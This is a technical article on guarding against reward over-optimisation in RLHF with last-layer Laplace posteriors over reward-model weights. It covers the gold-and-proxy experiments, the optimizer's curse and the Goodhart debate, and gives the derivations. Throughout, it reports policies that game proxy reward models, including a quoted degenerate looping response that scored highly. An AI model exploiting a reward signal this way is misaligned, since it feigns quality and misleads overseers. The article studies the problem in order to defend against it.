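# Laplace posteriors over reward-model weights as a guard against reward over-optimisation

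## Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. It learns from people's choices between a limited number of responses. Developers of large language models then use it in place of human judges, because it can score far more responses than anyone has time to read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model, called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model.

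Training against a reward model searches for responses with high scores, some of which are good and some of which are scored too highly. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. One proposed guard puts a probability distribution over the weights of the reward model's last layer and derives rewards from that distribution instead of from a single set of weights. A normal (Laplace) approximation allows the distribution to be computed with little computation. Whether this guard can work depends on what a reward model learns and where its errors come from.

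### From preferences to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one the annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects rewards to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose response A has reward 2.0 and response B has reward 0.5. The difference in reward, called the margin, is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A in 82 comparisons out of 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.20 and training changes the weights only slightly. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70 and training makes a larger change that lowers the margin.

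The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes no prediction, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Preference data therefore don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. A reward of 7 can be interpreted only relative to a chosen zero point, often the average reward of the policy before optimisation.

The network behind r is usually a language model with a new last layer. Everything below that layer is the backbone, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector of features h(x, y). The last layer, the reward head, multiplies the features by a vector of weights w:

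r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

Some reward heads also add a constant, but it cancels in every margin, so the margin between A and B is w · (h(A) − h(B)). With two features, the weights w = (1, 0.5) and the feature vectors h(A) = (1.5, 1) and h(B) = (0.5, 0) give the rewards 2.0 and 0.5 from the example above. Real reward models have hundreds or thousands of features, but the arithmetic is the same.

Some of a reward model's errors come from w itself. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected 1,203 pairs in which one response is sound and the other has a planted flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. Eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Larger models were not always more accurate, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 3 billion. The team then took pairs that a reward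 model had ranked wrongly, averaged the feature differences between the flawed and the sound responses, and removed from w its component along those directions. This raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by 21 percentage points on average, without changing the backbone. The result is encouraging for a guard that works on the reward head alone, but the repair relied on labelled examples of the flaws, which a guard against unknown flaws would not have.

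### Two ways to optimise against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. No weights change. Increasing n optimises more strongly for high scores.

Researchers measure the strength of the search by the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability that the optimised policy gives its own responses and the probability that the starting policy gives them. For best-of-n there is a formula:

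KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy can be derived by replacing each response's score with its percentile u among the starting policy's responses. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for sixteen samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for sixty thousand. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) notes that for real language models the formula is only an upper bound.

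Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, usually to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Many current algorithms estimate the direction of each update from a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. Rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.0, so the advantages are 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so policy training, like preference training, depends only on reward differences. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identify the sign of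 the advantage as critical. If an error in the reward model flips the sign, the update reinforces a response that it should suppress.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Measuring over-optimisation requires estimating true quality at every stage of the search, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges. Most later experiments on the subject, including those on Bayesian reward models, copy their design.

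A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stands in for human labellers. It labels 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these labels. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning then optimises a policy against a proxy, without access to the gold model, and the gold model scores the resulting responses. Because the gold score defines true quality within the experiment, any gap between the two scores reflects what the proxy failed to learn.

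Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward over the starting policy followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β fitted separately for each method (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the damage that accumulates later. For best-of-n the curve is a parabola. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held, so the formula is more than a curve drawn through known points.

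Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. Training on four times as many comparisons also brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same data four times brought none. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it halted the policy sooner without improving the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL values are not comparable between the two methods.

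Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold reward fall after its peak. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward is also normal. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold on average, but the gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall mainly to optimisation producing responses unlike those in the training pairs. For such responses, the relation between proxy and gold weakens or reverses. For example, a proxy that has learned from answers of moderate length that longer is better will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

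The reversal can do harm even when confined to a small region, because best-of-n selects the highest-scoring response. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top-scoring responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. When this affected only the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onwards. They also proved, under an idealised description of best-of-n, that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This means there is a single best n, but finding it requires some access to the true reward.

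### Newer models and a concrete failure

The effect has persisted in models released since. Ono and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with group-relative training in 2026. For a 1-billion-parameter policy summarising Reddit posts, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed while proxy reward kept rising. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy beat human-written reference answers 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 26.9% afterwards. But the outcome depends on the task and the model. On the Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's win rate rose from 35.6% to 89.9% under the same training, with no guard against over-optimisation.

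Collecting more preference data only slowly increases the maximum gold-reward gain from optimising against a proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The maximum gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but both curves flatten, so collecting more preferences is an expensive way to counter over-optimisation.

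Judges that write out a verdict instead of computing w · h have the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such judges to train story-writing policies and rated the stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. One policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly, but produced policies with a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model check responses against lists of criteria. With a weak checker on medical questions, a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, the share stayed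 between 15% and 21%. These results show that better judges have reduced the problem without removing it. A distribution over reward-head weights does not carry over directly to either kind of judge, because neither has such a head.

Yang and colleagues print a response from a heavily over-optimised policy. Their policies and proxy reward models came from Pythia, a family of small open language models, and the gold reward model had 7 billion parameters. The prompt was "Give an example of a company that gives back to the community." The response names no company. It opens with a sentence about judging firms by their donations and sponsorships, moves on to what companies should ensure, and ends in a loop: "ensure integrity and quality and ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The proxy reward was 7.1 and the gold reward was −0.9. The two rewards are on different scales, so the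 8-point gap has no meaning by itself. The training run gives better evidence of over-optimisation, because the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward dropped steeply after a few thousand steps.

### Limited data and noisy labels

The training data for a proxy trained on ordinary answers probably included few comparisons involving text like this, so it did little to determine the score. Uncertainty that comes from limited data, and that more data would reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty. It differs from label noise, which arises when annotators disagree or choose carelessly.

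The best prediction for two pairs of responses can be 50% for different reasons. For the first pair, thousands of similar comparisons have split evenly, so the margin is well established and close to 0. For the second, the training data contain nothing similar, and the margin could lie anywhere between −3 and 3. Further comparisons would leave the first prediction at 50% but could move the second to 5% or 95%. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for disagreement among annotators, since a probability between 0 and 1 implies that some labels will favour each response, but it does not represent how well the data have determined the margin.

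Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with noise-free labels. Noise does slow learning. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free ones. The gain still grew roughly as √(log M), but the fit was looser, and they suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Noisy labels add to epistemic uncertainty because each one carries less information about w.

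Training returns a single w, a point estimate, which gives one margin for each pair. A margin of 0 therefore looks the same whether the data support it well or provide little evidence about it. With the backbone held fixed, uncertainty about a margin comes from uncertainty about w. A probability distribution over w can represent this uncertainty by giving a narrow range of margins for a pair whose margin is well supported and a wide range for one whose margin is not.

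## Why averaging over plausible rewards might help

A distribution over reward-head weights gives every response a range of possible rewards, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning use a single number for each response. The simplest way to get one is to average over the distribution. The case for averaging comes from decision analysis, the study of choices between options of uncertain value, and starts from a problem that affects anyone who picks the highest of several estimates.

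### The optimizer's curse

An option chosen for having the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It happens even if each estimate is right on average, because an estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to be the highest.

If three options are all worth 0 and each is estimated with an error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With thirty options the disappointment is about 2, as Luke Muehlhauser noted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. In a correction to their original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 for three options whose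 true values are spaced one error standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 for a spacing of three. The original article gave 0.22 for a spacing of one, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) contains a short proof. Let μ stand for true values and v for estimates. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then

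μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_k − v_m ≤ μ_m − v_m.

The first step holds because v_k is at least v_m, and the second because μ_m is at least μ_k. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or less, and exactly zero only if the chooser never picks the wrong option.

The same arithmetic applies to best-of-n. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's scores add an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Because the error varies as much as the true rewards, the true reward of the top-scoring response averages half its score, about 1.8. With 10,000 responses, the highest score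 averages 5.4 and the true reward of that response averages 2.7. The growth is slow because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 log n), a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n.

Choosing by a threshold causes the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that appear to help. Suppose a change does 1 unit of harm and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The change passes only when the error exceeds 1, and the error then averages 1.53. The harmful change, when accepted, therefore appears to bring a gain of about 0.5 on average.

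In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it, an effect called the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats best-of-n over-optimisation as a related effect and gives two examples of the curse. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01.

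### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how true values vary before anyone measures them. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the reading into a posterior, and the chooser ranks options by the posterior mean. If both the true values and the errors are normal, the calculation is

posterior mean = prior mean + s × (reading − prior mean), where s = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

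Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the error. With τ = σ = 1, s is one half, and the highest reading, 3.5, shrinks to about 1.8, which is the response's expected true value.

Shrinking every reward score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. Best-of-100 would return the same response, with a more accurate estimate of its reward. In group-relative training, every advantage would halve and keep its sign. Andrew Gelman (2026) argues more generally in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, which does not by itself imply a bad choice. Averaging therefore can't improve best-of-n if all scores are equally noisy.

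Unequal noise can change which response has the highest expected true value. Suppose the true values again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Response A has a reading of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and response B has a reading of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Reading | Standard deviation of error | s | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
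| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Ranking by readings selects A, but ranking by posterior means selects B. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same reversal in selection between groups: a fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many members of the noisier group, while an evaluator who shrinks scores favours the group whose scores are more precise.

A reader of Muehlhauser's essay illustrated the reversal with boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labelled accurately. Nine others held 45 each, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest read 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets five fewer coins than the accurate box held. Anyone who knew how noisy the other labels were, and roughly how many coins such boxes hold, would do better to choose the accurate box.

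A very high reading can imply a lower expected true value than a moderate one, even when the noise level of each reading is unknown. Suppose nine readings in ten have an error of standard deviation 0.5 and one in ten has an error of standard deviation 5, with no way to tell them apart. If true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a reading of 2 implies an expected true value of about 1.4. A reading of 5 implies only 0.2, because a reading that high almost certainly contains a large error. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, found the same pattern when the size of the error varied continuously, with the expected true value peaking at moderate readings and falling back towards the prior mean at very high ones. Random error can thus produce a fall like the one in gold reward if its size varies, and the posterior mean would anticipate that fall.

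All this requires a prior, which can sometimes come from the readings themselves. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (2023), a survey of methods from genetics, describes Tweedie's formula. For a reading z with normal error of standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is z plus the slope of log p(z), where p is the density of all readings. In the best-of-100 example that slope is −z/2, which again halves the winner's reading. Geneticists can estimate p because they measure a very large number of variants with errors of known size. Reward-model developers have many scores but don't know the size of each score's error.

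### The no-disappointment guarantee

The examples treat each response as having its own reading and error. In a reward model, all responses share the weights w, so their errors are related. The main argument for averaging still holds because it doesn't need independent errors.

Let r be the unknown true reward function and D the preference data. A prior over r and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each possible r, determine a posterior. The posterior-mean reward of a response y is

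m(y) = E[r(y) | D].

Now let some procedure choose a response ŷ using only D and perhaps random numbers. It may be best-of-n, a long run of reinforcement learning or a deliberate search for the highest m. Since the procedure has no information about r beyond the data, learning which response it chose reveals nothing further about r. Hence

E[r(ŷ) | D, ŷ] = m(ŷ).

If the prior and likelihood are correct, the posterior-mean reward of the chosen response equals its expected true reward, however extensive the search was. The true rewards of individual choices will be higher or lower than this estimate, but the errors average out to zero.

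A posterior mean equals the average true value across all the options that could have produced the data. Raw readings lack this property even when they are unbiased, because unbiasedness only means that repeated measurements of one option average to its true value. The chooser knows the data but not the true value, so the relevant average holds the data fixed.

Using the posterior mean also leads to better choices. If k maximises the posterior mean m and another rule based on the same data picks j, then the expected true reward of k, m(k), is at least that of j, m(j). *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also derives this result, which goes beyond the unbiased forecasts that the original remedy was meant to provide.

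A risk-neutral Bayesian wants the highest average true reward and trusts the posterior, so they have no reason to add a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one response has a posterior mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.2 and 0.9, so the penalised rule picks the second response and loses 0.2 of reward on average. A developer might still accept that loss because a very bad response does more harm than a very good one does good. In that case they should average the benefit or harm instead of the reward, and that average already accounts for the risk. The other reason to add a penalty is distrust of the posterior.

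In simulations, selection distorts Bayesian estimates much less than ordinary unbiased ones. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (2025) covers 18,368 simulated medical trials. Among those with statistically significant results, the ordinary estimates overstated the effect size by 0.21 on average, while the Bayesian estimates understated it by 0.01. The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary intervals.

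The guarantee weakens when the assumptions are wrong. In the earlier example, true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A developer who believes the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 will multiply readings by 0.8 instead of 0.5. When choosing from 100 responses, the developer expects a true reward of 2.8 and gets 1.8 on average. With 10,000 responses, the figures are 4.4 and 2.7. The gap is smaller than with raw readings, but it still grows with the number of responses. A very wide prior removes the shrinkage and brings back the full curse. This can happen even though the proof appears to hold for any prior, because the proof assumes that true rewards are drawn from the chosen prior, which may differ from their actual distribution.

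### The dispute over Goodhart's law

Writers on AI safety have debated averaging in discussions of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to a goal once someone optimises the measure. Muehlhauser called the solution to the optimizer's curse "rather straightforward": treat the estimates as uncertain and combine them with a suitable prior. Readers objected that the hard part is finding that prior. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic and that precise probabilities cannot capture every kind of uncertainty. With a reward head, a prior over w is easy to write down, but it may not be accurate.

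Stuart Armstrong, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), defended averaging, provided the designer includes everything known about the goal. In Armstrong's example, people care about 5 known variables and 100 unknown ones among 1,000 candidates. An agent has a budget of 1,000 units to divide among the variables, with diminishing returns on each. If its objective contains only the 5 known variables, it puts 200 units into each and nothing into the rest. If it maximises the expected average over all 105, it also invests in the candidates, except those that take 40 times as many units to improve. If the designer adds that people's values are fragile, so that the worst-served variable determines the outcome, the agent also protects these harder-to-improve candidates once there are about 40 of them, because people then almost certainly care about at least one.

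A reward head of the form w · h trades one feature against another at a constant rate, whatever the value of w. Averaging over w therefore can't introduce the idea that losing a single important feature ruins a response. The backbone would have to supply a feature that already expresses it.

Armstrong also asked when maximising the average reward differs from maximising the most likely reward function. Suppose R1 has probability 0.6, R2 has probability 0.4, and four responses score as follows.

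| Response | R1 | R2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

If only A and B are available, the average and the likelier reward function, R1, both favour A. If C is added, it has the highest average, but R1 alone still favours A. Averaging helps here because C is a compromise that does well under both reward functions. Without such a compromise, averaging usually leads to the same choice as using the likelier reward function alone.

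Averaging changes nothing when the uncertainty is symmetric. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong described an agent that knows its proxy may be wrong but considers every possible error as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it were certain. Knowing which way the errors run breaks the symmetry. For example, if a nail factory counts straight pieces of metal, we should expect extreme production to yield fewer real nails than the count suggests. A normal distribution over w is symmetric about its centre, so the same cancellation could stop averaging from guarding against over-optimisation.

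Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the kind of Goodhart's law that comes from selecting on noise. Demski questioned why the average of several roughly correct reward functions should be safe to optimise if each of them is unsafe. The average is another roughly correct function, which may withstand more optimisation before it fails but could fail just as badly. For example, response D has the highest average in the table but is the worst of the four if R2 is correct. Demski argued that a true reward with a weight below one half has no guaranteed influence on the outcome, because the other candidates can always outweigh it.

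Demski's main objection is to the guarantee's assumptions. Bayesian methods usually need realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. For a reward head, some w would have to reproduce the true reward from the backbone's features. If the backbone gives a sound response and a flawed one the same features, every w gives them the same reward, so the posterior puts all its probability on a margin of 0 between them.

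Demski prefers calibrated learning, in which a system compares its estimates with outcomes and corrects any consistent error. If options with estimates above 0.99 prove to be worth 0.5 on average, the system lowers those estimates and chooses other options. But it needs many similar cases to learn this correction, so extreme values that it has rarely encountered remain a danger. Over-optimised responses pose this danger because they are unlike the training data.

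Adversaries are a further difficulty because they can place errors exactly where the chooser will look. Demski suggests that randomised choice may help, for example by sampling from the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum. Armstrong had conceded in the discussion of the 2018 post that the model doesn't really handle adversaries.

In a reply to Demski, Armstrong accepted that realizability is necessary. In Armstrong's research programme, a defined procedure constructs the correct preferences from observations of people, so they belong to the set of hypotheses by definition, provided the set is large enough. Armstrong disputed the claim about weights below one half, arguing that it holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. Steep losses under one hypothesis can outweigh moderate gains under the others. In the table, if R2 gave D a reward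 of −5 instead of −1, D's average would fall from 0.8 to −0.8 and C would have the highest average. Armstrong wrote that a designer has to include this kind of information to have any chance of defeating Goodhart's law.

Demski agreed that extra assumptions could reduce the problem but doubted that they would remove it. Hypotheses that fit the same data tend to give familiar options similar scores, so a familiar option is unlikely to score well under some hypotheses and very badly under others. Scores differ more for unfamiliar options, which are far more numerous, so a strong search is likely to find one that scores very highly under most hypotheses and terribly under a few.

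The AI Safety Camp group sided with Armstrong on the ideal case and with Demski on the practical one. Their report concludes that maximising the average is optimal under an ideal posterior, but a real agent has only an estimate of that posterior. The estimated average is therefore a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to optimising it too. Data-driven decision-making has a similar weakness. When analysts use a model estimated from data to predict the benefits of a learned decision rule, the winner's curse makes the predictions too optimistic, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin note in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026).

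In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong accepted that the Goodhart problem always remains if the objective omits a variable that matters. An AI that values only economic output and human survival has no reason to protect happiness, however it weights those two. When designers have all the relevant variables, Armstrong still preferred averaging over plausible rewards to judging each option by its worst plausible reward. On this view, designers can build any good reason for caution into the hypotheses and their weights. A posterior over w can reflect such reasons only if the backbone's features represent what the designers are worried about.

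## Fitting a Laplace posterior to the final layer

With the backbone held fixed, learning w from preference pairs is a form of logistic regression with one weight per feature. The posterior over w, given a prior and the Bradley–Terry likelihood, has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the idea in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) surveys modern variants and provides a software library that, by default, treats only the last layer as uncertain.

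*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes this last-layer version as a normal distribution over the last layer, multiplied by a point mass at the trained values of all earlier layers. The posterior therefore contains no uncertainty about the features, and a poor backbone limits everything computed from them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, found that methods with a fixed backbone worked much better when the backbone came from an existing reward model than from a general language model.

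### The steps

The procedure starts from a backbone and a set of n labelled preference pairs.

1. Freeze the backbone, run both responses of every pair through it, and store the feature difference u = h(preferred) − h(rejected).
2. Choose a prior for w. The usual choice is N(0, I/λ), which makes the weights independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision.
3. Find the MAP estimate w*, the weights that minimise the negative log posterior L(w) = −Σ log σ(w · u) + (λ/2)|w|².
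4. Compute the margin m = w* · u of every pair and the matrix H = Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) u uᵀ + λI.
5. Invert H. The approximate posterior is N(w*, H⁻¹).

All of this takes little computation and memory by the standards of language models. With 60,000 pairs and 4,096 features, the stored differences take up about 1 gigabyte and H about 67 megabytes. Computing H takes about a trillion multiplications, or seconds on a modern graphics processor. Daxberger and colleagues found that the last-layer approximation needed almost no extra computing resources in image classifiers, while several rival Bayesian methods and ensembles needed two to five times as much as a single network.

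### Deriving the curvature

Each pair contributes −log σ(m) to L. The first derivative of this loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and the second is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Because m = w · u, the pair adds −(1 − σ(m)) u to the gradient of L with respect to w, and σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) u uᵀ to the matrix of second derivatives. The prior adds λw to the gradient and λI to the matrix.

The gradient is zero at the MAP estimate, so

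λw* = Σ (1 − σ(m)) u.

The MAP weights w* are a linear combination of the pairs' feature differences, with larger coefficients for pairs whose labels are less probable under the fitted model. If no pair differs along some direction, w* has no component in that direction.

The second-order expansion of L around w* is

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

The second-order Taylor expansion of the loss L(w) around its minimum w* has no first-order term because the gradient is zero there. The posterior density is proportional to e^(−L(w)), so putting the expansion into the exponent gives a normal density with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of L at w*.

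The factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the variance of the label, which is a Bernoulli variable. It equals 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at a margin of 3. Comparisons with a predictable outcome therefore provide little information about w. The factor is the same at m and −m, so it doesn't depend on which response won.

The matrix u uᵀ adds curvature along u and in no direction perpendicular to it. Doubling the feature difference quadruples the curvature. The last term, λI, adds the same curvature in every direction, so H always has an inverse. Without it, a direction with no data would have infinite variance.

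Anyone implementing this from the literature should check the sign of the prior's curvature term. Daxberger and colleagues print one formula with a minus sign there, and later papers on language models contain an equivalent error. As written, these formulas would give a negative variance to any direction without data.

For a linear head, H is the exact matrix of second derivatives, and L has a single minimum. The only approximation is treating the posterior as normal, and these properties don't show how accurate that is in large models.

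### The variance of a reward and of a margin

Under the approximate posterior, the reward of a response with features h has mean w* · h, which is the reward under the MAP weights, and variance hᵀH⁻¹h. For two responses to the same prompt with feature difference u, the reward margin has mean w* · u and variance uᵀH⁻¹u.

The variance of a single response's reward can be much larger than the variance of the margin between two responses. Suppose one feature records the topic of the prompt and has the same value for every response to it. Then u is zero in that feature for every training pair, so the data add nothing to H there, and the feature's weight keeps its prior variance of 1/λ however many pairs the developer collects. That variance affects the reward of every response but cancels in the margin between two responses to the same prompt.

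Written out, the variance of a margin is

h(A)ᵀH⁻¹h(A) + h(B)ᵀH⁻¹h(B) − 2 h(A)ᵀH⁻¹h(B).

The last term is twice the covariance of the two rewards, and it removes the shared part. Adding only the first two terms, as if the rewards were independent, counts that part twice.

The same cancellation occurs in group-relative training. Ono and colleagues show that with a linear head, a response's advantage depends on its features h minus the group's average features h̄. The advantage's variance under the posterior is therefore (h − h̄)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h̄).

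### An example with two features

This example uses λ = 1 and 100 training pairs. In each pair, the responses differ by 1 in feature one and don't differ in feature two. If the response with more of feature one won 74 of the 100 comparisons, the MAP weights are about (1, 0), which gives each pair a margin of about 1.

At a margin of 1, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is 0.197. The 100 pairs add 19.7 to the first diagonal entry of H and nothing elsewhere, so

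H = diag(20.7, 1).

The standard deviation of each weight is one over the square root of its entry, which gives 0.22 for feature one and 1 for feature two. The data have reduced the first weight's standard deviation to less than a quarter of its prior value and left the second's unchanged.

Now compare three new responses to one prompt. Response A has features (1.5, 3), B has (0.5, 3) and C has (1.5, 5).

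| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 1.5 | 3.02 |
| Reward of B | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| Margin of A over B | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Margin of C over A | 0.0 | 2.00 |

The margin between A and B is more than four standard deviations above zero, even though they seem impossible to rank from their individual rewards. Nearly all the uncertainty in each reward comes from the weight on feature two, and it cancels in the margin because A and B have the same value for that feature. It does not cancel between A and C, which differ in feature two.

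The choice between the two variances affects published evaluations. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison as confident only if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. For linear heads, each interval extends half a standard deviation either side of the mean. In the example, A's interval runs from about 0.0 to 3.0 and B's from about −1.0 to 2.0, so a well-supported comparison counts as unconfident. The preference loss ignores additive constants, which could make the spread of rewards across an ensemble of reward models misleadingly large, so for ensembles the study adds a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero. It gives no such correction for the Bayesian linear head. Using uᵀH⁻¹u for pairs, or subtracting the group's average features before computing a variance, would avoid the problem.

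The precision gained from more data depends on the labels. If the response with more of feature one had won all 100 comparisons, the MAP weight would be about 3.4 and its standard deviation would be 0.49, more than twice the earlier 0.22, because unanimous labels show that the weight is large but not how large.

### Cheaper forms of H

Two common simplifications change what H contains. The first drops the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), leaving H = Σ u uᵀ + λI. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work by Das and colleagues in doing this. Their reason is that the factor depends on w, so whenever new labels change the MAP estimate, the whole sum needs recomputing. Without the factor, each new pair simply adds u uᵀ, and the inverse can be updated directly:

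(H + u uᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹u)(H⁻¹u)ᵀ / (1 + uᵀH⁻¹u).

With d features, this takes on the order of d² operations per pair, whereas inverting H again takes on the order of d³.

The second simplification keeps only the diagonal of H. This cuts storage from d² numbers to d and makes inversion trivial, but it ignores all correlations between weights.

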